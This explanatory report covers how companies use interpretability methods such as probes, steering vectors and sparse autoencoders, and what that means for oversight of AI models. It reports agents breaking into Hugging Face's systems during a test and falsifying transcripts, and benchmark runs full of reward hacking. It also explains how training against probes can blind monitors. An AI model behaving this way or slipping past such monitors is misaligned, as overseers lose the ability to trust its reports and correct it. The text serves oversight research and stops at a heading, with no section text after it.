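# Commercial use of interpretability methods and its effect on oversight

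## What do interpretability methods read, and what does oversight need from them?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Some methods read the numbers a model computes along the way, and others change those numbers to alter what the model does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists among the field's goals both monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous behaviour and improving how models train and run. The second goal is the one that interests companies, because a method that makes a model cheaper, more accurate or easier to control is worth money. The two goals can conflict, because if a company trains a model against an internal signal, that signal may then reveal less about the model.

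### From text to activations

A language model predicts the next piece of a text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe this as a running sum, in which each layer computes two things and adds them to what is already there:

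new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention part brings in information from other tokens, so the vector for "bank" can reflect the word "river" earlier in the sentence. The feed-forward part transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a large matrix to give every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

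Activations are the numbers the model computes at one layer while it processes a piece of text. In a large model there are thousands of them per token, and a single one rarely means much, since individual units tend to respond to several unrelated things. Directions are often more informative. A direction is a fixed mixture of all the numbers, such as "twice the first plus the second". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations (2026)* gives a simple formal version of why this can work. It treats an activation h as a sum of vectors, one for each concept present:

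h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

In this picture, a false claim written in French adds a "false" vector and a "French" vector to the total, and measuring how far h extends along the "false" vector shows whether that concept is present. Other concepts distort this measurement unless the concept vectors are roughly at right angles to each other. The vectors are rarely at exact right angles, and a concept's direction can shift from one layer to the next, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models (2026)* points out.

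The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent features as directions. An early sign of it was that, in some word models, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has known counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is almost too easy to satisfy, because each success holds for one concept, at one layer, in one model, on one dataset. One of the survey's examples is a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear classifiers that tried to read whether a square held a black or a white piece were right 62 to 75% of the time. When the researchers had them distinguish "my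 piece" from "your piece" instead, accuracy reached 99%. So when a search for a concept fails, the model may still represent it in a form the researcher did not think of.

### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect a concept, such as a false claim. To build one, a researcher collects texts with and without the concept, runs them through the model, saves the activations and fits the classifier to the labels. A linear probe computes

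score = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying w and h entry by entry and adding the results. The probe flags the text if the score is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (1, 1) for honest statements and (3, 2) for false claims. A simple choice for w is the difference between the averages, (2, 1). Setting b to −5.5 makes the score zero halfway between them. A new statement with activation (2.5, 2) then scores 2 × 2.5 + 1 × 2 − 5.5 = 1.5, and the probe flags it at a threshold of zero. A statement at (2, 1) scores −0.5 and passes, although a lower threshold of −1 would flag it.

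In the example, a linear probe can't distinguish an activation at (1.5, 4) from one at (2.5, 2). The two are far apart, but both score 1.5 because the score depends only on position along w. The probe's w and b are also fixed, while the model's activations change with further training. If that training moved the average activation for false claims, the same probe could give the same text a different score.

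One concept can also show up along many directions. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones, then repeatedly removed the direction they found and searched for another. They counted about 20 directions in a model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) and nearly 100 in two larger models. Probes on the smallest models they tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, did no better than chance.

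Sharkey and colleagues describe two limits that apply to all probes. A probe can find only concepts that somebody has already defined well enough to label. It also detects correlations, so a good score does not establish that the model uses the information to produce its output.

### How good is a detector?

A monitor is any detector, working on activations or on text, that flags unwanted behaviour. Imagine one that checks 10,000 outputs, of which 100 contain a false claim:

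| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No false claim | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The true positive rate is the share of bad outputs that the monitor catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of good outputs that it flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Because good outputs are so much more common than bad ones, even this low rate means that 99 of the 179 flags someone has to review are false alarms.

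Lowering the threshold raises both rates. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad output scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most false claims when its threshold is set to allow few false positives. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on everyday tasks in simulated apps, under pressures such as a conflicting order from an authority. A judging model compared what the agents reported with the record of what they had done. The researchers also replayed runs by Google's Gemini through a smaller open model and trained probes on that model's activations. On 37 runs with an explicit false claim and 295 without, the AUROC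 was 0.979. The probe caught 7 of the 37 at a 1% false positive rate, 21 at 2%, and all of them at 5%.

With only 37 positive cases, each run accounts for almost three percentage points, so the rates are approximate. But the gap between 0.979 and 7 out of 37 is too large for this imprecision to explain. The false positive rate is also per turn, and runs in the benchmark average 16 turns. If errors were independent, a 1% false positive rate per turn would cause a false alarm in about one in seven honest runs.

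### Rewards and the KL penalty

Much of the training that shapes a finished model is reinforcement learning. The model writes outputs, a reward function gives each one a number, and training makes the highly rewarded outputs more likely. The number can come from a second model that predicts human preferences, from a program that checks an answer, or from a probe. The reward is a proxy for success at the intended task, and it can be a poor one. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model that passes its benchmark by reading the tests, and that may receive as much reward as one that solves the problem. Getting a high training reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking.

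Developers often add a cost for straying too far from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on training language models, gives the standard form, which in slightly simplified notation is

adjusted reward = reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The developer samples an output from the trained model and subtracts its log-probability under the reference model from its log-probability under the trained model. If the log-probability is −14 under the reference model and −10 under the trained model, the difference is 4, and with a penalty weight β of 0.05 the output loses 0.2 of its reward. This KL penalty limits the damage a flawed reward can do, but it does not repair the reward, as *Wasserstein Distributionally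 Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2026)* stresses. The penalty applies to output probabilities, so it constrains activations only indirectly. An overseer also cannot assume that a developer uses it. Lambert notes that the training recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 omit it, and that in one of his own team's projects a small penalty made training collapses milder but lowered the reward, so the team set it to zero.

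### What an overseer needs from a signal

An overseer, meaning whoever has to judge whether a model behaves as intended, wants a signal that tracks the behaviour itself, not something that often accompanies it. A probe for deception might also respond when a model reads about deception in a novel. Sharkey and colleagues think such a probe can still be useful because it also catches deception by the model, but each false alarm takes up the overseer's attention.

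The signal should also work on cases nobody has labelled. If a developer knows about a behaviour and has a good test for it, a probe that finds it again adds little. A method is useful for oversight to the extent that it reveals unwanted behaviour the developer has not found by other means. Probes are at their weakest here because they are trained on labelled examples. Testing them on data unlike their training data helps, but it cannot cover behaviour nobody has thought of.

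Finally, the signal should not have been a training target. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. If a model is trained to lower a probe's score for false claims, it may stop making false claims, or its activations may change so that the probe no longer detects them. An overseer cannot tell from the score alone which of the two happened.

Telling them apart requires a held-out check, a test of the model's behaviour that played no part in training it. Researchers can also hold out probes. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity (2025)* describes training a small Google model, Gemma-3-1B, against one set of probes and then measuring whether separately trained probes still detect toxic text. Held-out probes are a weaker safeguard than a test of behaviour because both sets of probes depend on the same model's activations and could fail together.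 Some researchers would reserve all interpretability methods for testing, though this is disputed.

Goodhart's law suggests that an internal signal will become less reliable if a developer optimizes a model against it, but not by how much. For oversight, experiments are needed to determine how much the signal still reveals afterwards and whether that depends on how the developer used it.

### Five uses of a signal

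The same probe or direction can serve in quite different ways. From the least direct pressure on the signal to the most direct, they are:

1. Reading only. The overseer computes a score and acts on it, by blocking an output or opening an investigation, and the model stays as it was.
2. Changing or selecting outputs at run time. The developer adds a steering vector, a direction that makes some behaviour more or less likely, to the activations, or uses a probe's score to choose among possible continuations. The model's weights stay the same.
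3. Selecting training data. The developer removes examples that a probe or some other internal measure links to an unwanted behaviour, then trains on the rest. Goodfire's *Large Language Models*, a page on the work of an interpretability company, describes filtering of this kind.
4. Rewarding outputs. The score becomes part of the reward in reinforcement learning, and the model learns to write outputs that score well. Goodfire reports using internal representations this way to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that models make up.
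5. Training through the probe itself. The training procedure works out how each of the model's weights affects the score and adjusts the weights accordingly.

Rewarding outputs changes which texts the model writes, while training through the probe also directly changes the score the same text receives. Fel and colleagues add that if the probe runs on the model in training, its scores can shift even when training only rewards outputs, because every update alters the activations the probe depends on.

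Some practices fall between these uses. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, an online essay, also counts adding a steering vector during training and regularly retraining the probe while the model trains as ways to use model internals in training. Even reading internals can create selection pressure. A developer who retrains after every alarm and releases the first version that raises none is selecting models by the monitor's score, even though the score was never used in training.

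## Which methods have companies adopted, and why those?

Companies have adopted probes the most. At least three large companies run monitors that read activations, whereas no documented commercial product depends on contrastive decoding or probe-guided decoding. Steering vectors and data attribution fall in between. Vendors have offered tools for both, but there is little public evidence of what customers do with them.

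The evidence of adoption comes in four grades. A method that runs in a company's product has passed that company's own tests of cost and accuracy. A method that a vendor sells may have few buyers. A method included in a common software library is easy for developers to use, but they may not use it. A method that appears only in papers may never have been used outside research. For each method, the table gives the highest grade that the evidence supports.

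| Method | Highest grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Activation monitors, mostly probes | Running in a product | Rakuten, Google, Anthropic |
| Steering vectors | Sold by a vendor | Goodfire's first programming interface |
| Data attribution | Sold by a vendor | Goodfire's Silico platform |
| Contrastive decoding | In common libraries | Hugging Face's Transformers |
| Probe-guided decoding | Shown only in papers | Goodfire's work on hallucinations |

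The grade for data attribution is a little generous, because there is no documented case of a company using it to filter a commercial model's training data. Goodfire does sell a way to find which training examples caused a behaviour, and it has traced unwanted behaviour to single examples in the open training data of Ai2, a non-profit research institute. The Transformers library has offered DoLa, a version of contrastive decoding that compares a late layer with an early one. Anyone running an open model could try it without having to report it.

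### Rakuten's filter for personal data

The most detailed account of a paying customer concerns Rakuten, one of Japan's largest online retailers. Rakuten uses Goodfire's probes to find personal data in what people type into its AI systems, so that it does not pass private information to outside providers. In *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a Latent Space interview from February 2026, Goodfire's head of product, Myra Deng, said the system processes all of Rakuten's user queries every day. Goodfire had deployed the system a few months earlier.

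Rakuten wanted to remove the personal data and keep the rest of the message, so the probes had to judge each token separately, which is harder than classifying whole sentences. They also had to work in English and Japanese, and the way the model splits Japanese text into tokens caused many bugs. Goodfire couldn't train on real customers' personal data, so it trained the probes on synthetic examples and used real data only to measure how well they worked. If it had tested only on synthetic text, a probe that had merely learned patterns specific to that text could have looked accurate.

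Rakuten's use of probes to find personal data in messages is good evidence that probes can be useful in a product, though the account comes from the vendor. It is weaker evidence about oversight, because users put the data there and Rakuten knew in advance exactly what it wanted to find. A probe can be excellent at detecting personal data and still reveal nothing about unwanted behaviour in the model.

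### Google's and Anthropic's misuse monitors

Google uses probes in public versions of Gemini to detect attempts to misuse the model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*, Kramár and colleagues (2026) tested such probes on requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing kinds of probe performed badly when inputs shifted from short to long, which is a serious problem for a product that accepts whole documents. The team designed new kinds of probe for long inputs, but also had to train them on more varied data to make them reliable in other conditions, such as conversations with many turns.

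The researchers got the best accuracy with little computation by pairing a probe with a language model prompted to act as a judge. Anthropic arrived at a similar design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes a defence against jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a model to give help it should refuse. Lightweight classifiers check all traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more computation. The system uses linear probes alongside separate classifier models. By Anthropic's own measurements, it needed one-fortieth of the computation of the company's baseline, a classifier that judges each response in the context of the conversation. It refused 0.05% of production traffic.

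Most of the saving in a two-stage design comes from how rarely the second stage runs:

average cost = cost of first check + share passed on × cost of second check

If the first check uses almost no compute and passes on 2.5% of queries, the average compute per query is about one fortieth of what it would be if every query went to the second check. (Anthropic's saving came from several changes together, so this is an illustration, not a breakdown of its figure.) However, bad requests that the first check misses never reach the second. If a probe catches 90% of bad requests and the judge then catches 95% of those, together they catch 85.5%. A company can lower the probe's threshold to catch more, but it will then have to run the second check more often.

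### Why probes and not the others?

A linear probe needs far less arithmetic than a judge model. If a layer produces 4,096 numbers per token, the probe needs two operations for each number, or about 8,000 per token. A judge with 8 billion parameters needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads, or 16 billion, which is about two million times as many.

The comparison assumes that the company is running the model anyway, so the activations already exist. In that case, a probe also adds "no extra latency really", as Mark Bissell, an engineer at Goodfire, told Latent Space, whereas a separate judge means hosting a second model and waiting for its output. But a business that rents a model over the internet usually can't see its activations. It would have to run the text through an open model of its own, as Zhang, Yan and colleagues did with Gemini's transcripts in *AgentDecept*,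 and would lose much of the saving. This limits the market to companies that develop or host models.

Probes also don't change the model's weights, so a company can add, replace or switch off a probe without retraining the model and repeating all its tests. The benefit is easy to measure because the company can run a probe and a judge on the same labelled examples and compare their errors, delay and cost.

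Steering vectors share several of these advantages. But while the usual alternative to a probe is an expensive judge, the alternative to a steering vector is often a sentence of instructions in the prompt, which takes almost no effort to try. Deng said that when Goodfire offered steering through its first programming interface, the method performed worse than prompting and fine-tuning (further training on examples).

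Goodfire has kept working on steering, and the finance company Ramp has built a steering tool. In the interview, Bissell demonstrated steering on Kimi K2, a Chinese open model with about a trillion parameters. While the model was looking for a bug in a large codebase, Bissell switched on a direction associated with Gen Z slang. The model began to use slang in both its reasoning and its answers, and could still use its software tools. Bissell called the demonstration "pretty hacky", but it showed that steering a very large model in real time is technically feasible. Bissell also mentioned a direction for shorter answers, which is closer to something a customer would pay for.

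The decoding methods probably lack a commercial record for a similar reason. Contrastive decoding with a strong and a weak model requires running both for every token. It produces better answers, but customers can often get those by choosing a better model. Probe-guided decoding is at an earlier stage. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with two of Goodfire's founders, describes a hallucination probe that guides the model at run time and supplies a training reward (a method called RLFR). The interviewer introduces it as a first proof of concept.

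### Simple probes against sparse autoencoders

A more elaborate way to read activations is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite an activation h as a sum of directions from a long list:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The d's are the directions, b is a constant vector, and the f's are how strongly each direction is present. Training rewards a close reconstruction and keeps most of the f's at zero, so only a few directions represent any one token. Researchers don't specify which concepts the SAE should find, but label the directions afterwards, usually by collecting the texts that activate each one most strongly and looking for a pattern. The slang direction in Kimi K2 was number 43,205 on a list of such directions.

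A company that wants to detect harmful requests can train a classifier, or probe, on a model's raw activations or on the features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) extracts from them. Deng told Latent Space that probes on raw activations did better in many of Goodfire's tests, which covered hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data. Deng found this surprising. Probes on SAE features might be expected to do better, since the SAE has already separated the activation into concepts.

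There are good reasons to use a linear probe instead of a classifier built on SAE features. An SAE's reconstruction is only approximate, and the classifier can't use any information the SAE drops. If the SAE reconstructs the activation (3.0, 0.4) as (3.0, 0.0), the result is close, but a concept represented only in the second number is lost. The SAE's list of directions also reflects what was common in its training text, so a concept that a company cares about may be missing or spread over many entries. A linear probe avoids both problems because it can use the whole activation and is trained on labels for the one concept it has to detect.

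At Rakuten, however, a probe on SAE directions generalized best, which Deng attributes to noisy data. This is plausible, because a raw probe with thousands of adjustable weights can fit chance patterns in a poor dataset. The SAE's directions come from patterns in a much larger body of text, so a probe on them is less likely to do this. But noise is doubtful as a general explanation. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared the two approaches on 113 datasets, including conditions with wrong labels, few examples and test data unlike the training data. SAE probes did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage over ordinary methods.

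A company that already knows what it wants to detect should usually start with a simple probe. But a probe needs a labelled concept, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find directions that nobody specified, and one of those might correspond to a behaviour the developer didn't know about. Customers measure detection accuracy, which doesn't capture this advantage for oversight.

### Monitors for the model's own behaviour

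Rakuten's filter checks what users send, and the safeguards at Google and Anthropic mainly protect against users seeking dangerous help. An overseer also needs to know when a model misbehaves without being asked to. Interest in detecting such behavior grew after July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The public investigations relied on text from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the words "activation" and "interpretability" appear nowhere in the 91-page report by METR, an independent evaluator, or in OpenAI's 51-page report. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, on a small scale. The falsification is a reason to seek evidence beyond what agents write. But the incident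 is weak evidence that reading text fails, because OpenAI's monitor for written reasoning was not running at the time. OpenAI says the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

A better argument for activation monitors is that written reasoning may be getting less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore shifted from trying to explain networks completely towards safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

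The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on them in production. Lindsey, who helps build the tools, says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Using a monitor in a product therefore does not imply that the company would trust it on its own. A second monitor can be worth running if it catches a few extra cases, even if it misses many.

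Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Smith, Nanda and colleagues announced a shift from reverse-engineering models to solving practical safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. They also wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", meaning those of large models acting as agents in complex settings with long chains of reasoning, a description that fits the July incident.

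Goodfire has built probes for one such behaviour, reward hacking. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes Goodfire's tests of three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for AI agents. By Goodfire's count, between 50% and 96% of runs contained reward hacking, depending on the model and the benchmark. Goodfire seems to define the term broadly, since its examples include reasoning about hidden tests as well as copying a memorized solution against instructions.

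To find an internal signal, the researchers took the difference between average activations on simple synthetic code examples. They then searched internet text for the passages that most strongly activated the resulting direction. These included passages about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests and about an image-processing system that hid information to cheat at its task. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the direction represents a real concept rather than an accident of the synthetic examples.

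The direction probably does represent one. But the model was only reading about cheating in those passages, so the direction may respond to descriptions of cheating as well as to the model's own cheating, just as a deception probe can respond to a novel. Goodfire reports that its finished probes generalize well beyond their training data and catch cases that monitors of written reasoning miss.

Reward hacking was so common in these benchmarks that accuracy on them may also overstate how reliable a probe's flags would be where hacking is rarer. If a probe catches 80% of hacking runs and wrongly flags 10% of the others, 89% of its flags are correct when half of all runs involve hacking, but only about 7% are when one run in a hundred does.

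Goodfire's commercial argument for probes is about cost. Goodfire calls using a second language model to judge every output "prohibitively expensive", and gives the example of an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts. At 2,000 tokens each, the transcripts would total nearly a trillion tokens, and a judge priced at $1 per million tokens (an assumed price) could read them once for about $1 million, which a large developer can afford. But agents' transcripts can be far longer. At 200,000 tokens each, the cost would be nearly $100 million, and it would recur with every new batch. So the case for probes is strongest for continuous monitoring of long agent runs, and weaker for a single investigation.

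### Silico and the work for OpenAI

Goodfire sells its methods through Silico, a platform for examining and changing AI models. Customers can request access. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* lists probes, sparse autoencoders, causal analysis and data attribution among Silico's tools. A customer gives Silico's AI agent a research goal, and the agent plans and runs experiments and returns the results. Goodfire advertises the platform for finding out why a model fails, checking the health of its internal representations and improving its behaviour. These are the vendor's descriptions, and they do not show how often the diagnoses are right or how much the improvements are worth.

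OpenAI is the largest known customer for this kind of work. On 16 November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations would examine its models and safeguards: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its platform to analyse the insides of models. The main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, but Goodfire will also publish some of them.

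Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks much like contract work, and the comparison with Apollo supports that view. Apollo will publish two reports on whether models could covertly work against their developer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Goodfire's job is mostly to help OpenAI build better models, which may well make them safer but gives outsiders less evidence for judging their safety.

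OpenAI had also explored buying Goodfire for $5 billion or more, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, reportedly spoke with Goodfire several times while staff were trying to understand the summer's security breaches. Goodfire declined, according to Mowshowitz's account of the report. Investors had valued the company at $1.25 billion in February. The higher price suggests how much OpenAI expected from interpretability after the breaches, but it doesn't measure how well the methods work.

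### Is training on internals too much trouble?

Every interpretability method that companies have documented in their products reads activations without changing the weights. Whether companies will also use these signals in training depends partly on how difficult the engineering is. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, has argued that using model internals to train frontier models is too burdensome to happen soon. Commenters replied that it would require only small changes.

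Both sides may be right, but about different uses. The commenters have the better argument about using probes in reinforcement learning. It already relies on one or more reward models, and a frozen copy of the original model with a probe attached can serve as another. This requires extra computation, because the copy has to read every output, but little new code.

Training through the probe itself is harder. The training code must send a correction from the probe back through the model's earlier layers, which may be spread across thousands of chips. Engineers would have to do this without slowing the run, then convince themselves that it had not damaged the model in ways that appear only at full scale. Nanda's argument is much stronger here, because a developer with a very expensive run in progress has good reason to refuse even a small change whose benefit is uncertain.

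Monitoring could make it easier to adopt probe-based rewards. A developer who monitors a model's internals during training has to save activations, run probes on them and store the scores, which is most of what a probe-based reward needs. Goodfire's customers are already moving from monitoring toward training. Deng said in February that the company was in early discussions with Rakuten and others about using interpretability to train and customize models, after starting with a filter that only reads activations.

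Outsiders cannot easily tell how much developers use interpretability in training. Bissell said in the same interview that this had not "been done all that much before", but Goodfire cannot see every laboratory's training code, and it benefits from presenting the idea as new. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their complete reward functions or all the rules by which they select training data. They have reason to publicize a monitor, which reassures customers and regulators, but commercial reasons to keep a training method secret. The lack of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that no large developer trains on internal signals.

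For an overseer, knowing whether a probe's score was used to train the model matters more than the accuracy figures that companies publish. A probe used in training can have the same published error rate as one that only read the model's activations, and only the developer knows which kind it is. The "safety improvements" that OpenAI expects from Goodfire's findings could mean repairing a training task that makes cheating easy, or adding a probe's score to the reward, which would directly train the model to improve that score.

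## How do steering vectors change behaviour, and do they disturb what a monitor reads?

A developer can change a probe's score without training the model. Steering vectors change the same activations that probes read, so adding a vector for a behaviour such as deception shifts the score of a probe for that behaviour. The model's behaviour may or may not change too.

### Building the vector

The usual recipe starts with pairs of texts that differ in one respect. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, made pairs for deception out of 306 true facts. Both halves of a pair contain the same fact, cut off five words before its end, as the model's answer. Only the instruction at the top differs, describing the assistant as honest in one half and deceptive in the other. The researchers averaged the activations for each side and subtracted:

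v = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it

Whatever the activations represent about the facts themselves largely cancels, because both sides contain the same facts. While the model writes, the developer adds the vector at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets how strongly the vector steers the model, and a negative α steers it away from the behaviour. If h is (1, 1), v is (2, 1) and α is 0.5, the later layers receive (2, 1.5) instead of (1, 1). The developer can switch the vector off at any time.

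### Ramp's search for a layer and a strength

Choosing where to add the vector and how much of it to add takes trial and error. Ramp Labs' *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground* describes this process for a public tool that lets a user pick a concept and chat with a model steered towards it. Ramp builds each vector from about 70 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair have the same structure but different topics, such as tracking receipts and tracking workouts.

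Ramp tested steering on Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers, using every combination of eight sets of layers, five strengths, four concepts and eight prompts. A language model graded the 1,280 outputs. Some were unusable because they looped, turned to gibberish or missed the topic completely.

| Layers steered | Strength | Unusable outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 spread through the middle | 0.75 | 0% |
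| 12 in the middle | 0.75 | 13% |
| 13 from the middle to late | 0.55 | 57% |
| 12 late | 0.55 | 83% |
| 19 from the middle to late | 0.55 | 100% |
| All 38 candidates | 0.35 | 73% |

In the clearest comparison, between two blocks of 12 layers, steering the later block ruined most outputs even at a lower strength. Late layers turn the model's internal state into words. Ramp also found that steering early layers damaged grammar.

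The success of the five spread-out layers is harder to interpret. Ramp chose layers whose attention covers the whole text instead of a window of 1,024 tokens, and found that neighbouring layers with the narrow window did worse. But steering adds up across layers, so five layers at 0.75 receive less in total than twelve at 0.55. Each percentage is also based on only about 30 outputs. Ramp used the results to pick a default and doesn't claim that they hold generally.

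A steering strength (α) that works for one concept can fail for another. Ramp found that abstract concepts such as "absurdism" gave shorter vectors than concrete ones such as "marine biology", so the same α moved the activations less. Bajwa and Poesio corrected for differences in length by rescaling each vector so that α = 1 shifts the average activation without the behaviour to the average activation with it. Results also vary by model. Under heavy steering, the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B switched to Mandarin in the middle of English answers.

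### Why too little does nothing and too much gives gibberish

Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, attributes the narrow range in which steering works to the shape of concepts inside models. Many models arrange the days of the week in a circle. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Balsam says that a vector from Monday to Friday cuts straight across that circle, and "the middle of the circle is not a day" in any sense the model has learned.

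Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and Monday is at (1, 0). Friday is four-sevenths of the way round, at about (−0.90, −0.43), so the vector from Monday to Friday is (−1.90, −0.43). Adding a tenth of this vector to Monday's activation moves it to (0.81, −0.04), which is still closest to Monday, and the output barely changes. Adding half moves it to (0.05, −0.22), close to the empty centre, and adding the full vector moves it to Friday. Adding twice the vector moves it to (−2.80, −0.87), which is almost three times as far from the centre as any day, and the later layers have not been trained on activations like that.

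The remedy is to steer along the curve instead of in a straight line. Goodfire has an interactive figure that compares the two routes from Monday to Friday. Balsam says that steering along curves let the company control properties of proteins that straight vectors could not, such as the number of blades in a propeller-shaped protein. This takes more work, because someone has to find the curve first.

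Balsam uses this to explain the "sweet spot" that users found in Ember, an early Goodfire demo. The explanation works well for days of the week, but it may be incomplete for a behaviour such as honesty, where the shape is less obvious. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a different obstacle. In its experiments, adding a vector for a task at one layer had almost no effect when the vector was the size of the change that the task normally produces there. A much larger vector changed the answers in both models tested. A natural change of task probably alters many layers at once, so a change of natural size at one layer isn't enough. Effective steering can therefore require activations unlike any the model produces by itself.

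Strength can also change what a vector does. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also built two vectors that each work for their own task but steer towards an unrelated third task when added together. Hewitt found these vectors with an optimizer, so vectors computed the ordinary way, as the difference between two averages, may behave better, though Hewitt sees no reason to regard them as more natural. Either way, a developer has to test a vector at the strength that will be used in deployment.

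### What steering improves, and where it fails

Steering can raise a model's score on the targeted property above its original level while only partly undoing other damage from bad training data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on MASK, an honesty test, from 56.3% to 46.2%. Two variants of steering then added an honesty vector taken from the original model. They raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, but reduced misaligned answers only to 24.2% and 20.8%.

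Further training sometimes reduces misalignment more than steering does. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes agents that process both images and text and became misaligned after training on harmful examples. Training them again on harmless examples cut their misalignment score from 70.7 to 40.8, a larger reduction than steering produced.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steered three open models towards admitting that they did not know the answers to trivia questions. On questions that a model had failed to answer correctly in six attempts, steering made it decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often if its wrong answers had varied, but only 2 to 5 points more often if it had kept giving the same wrong answer. Steering was therefore least useful for confident errors, which are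 the most likely to mislead a user. It also rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one, even when the model had shown that it could produce the right one.

*AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark, compared methods for changing the behaviour of two small Gemma models and found that prompting outperformed every steering method, with fine-tuning second. Goodfire's early customers had a similar experience. This leaves steering a limited role in cases where a prompt doesn't work or a developer wants finer control than a prompt gives.

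Steering may become easier to set up. The feed-forward part of each layer consists of many units called neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the running sum, multiplied by how active the neuron is. Shone and Dunlap (2026) used these vectors for steering in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, which they wrote in Anthropic's fellows programme. They picked neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, without labelled examples. Steering with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

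The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reports that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This is evidence against the common view that individual neurons mix concepts too much to be good steering vectors. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, which matters more for oversight than the steering result.

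Most public uses of steering are demonstrations or research tools. Ramp calls Steer an experimental project that earns no revenue. Neuronpedia, a public research platform, offers steering through a website and an API. In another demonstration, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved a very small Qwen model's maths by editing the model's weights so that it got stuck in loops less often. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that the edit amounts to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the current activation. Goodfire sold steering, but Balsam now calls it "cheating as a solution" because it proves that a mechanism matters without repairing the model.

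### Adding the unwanted vector during training

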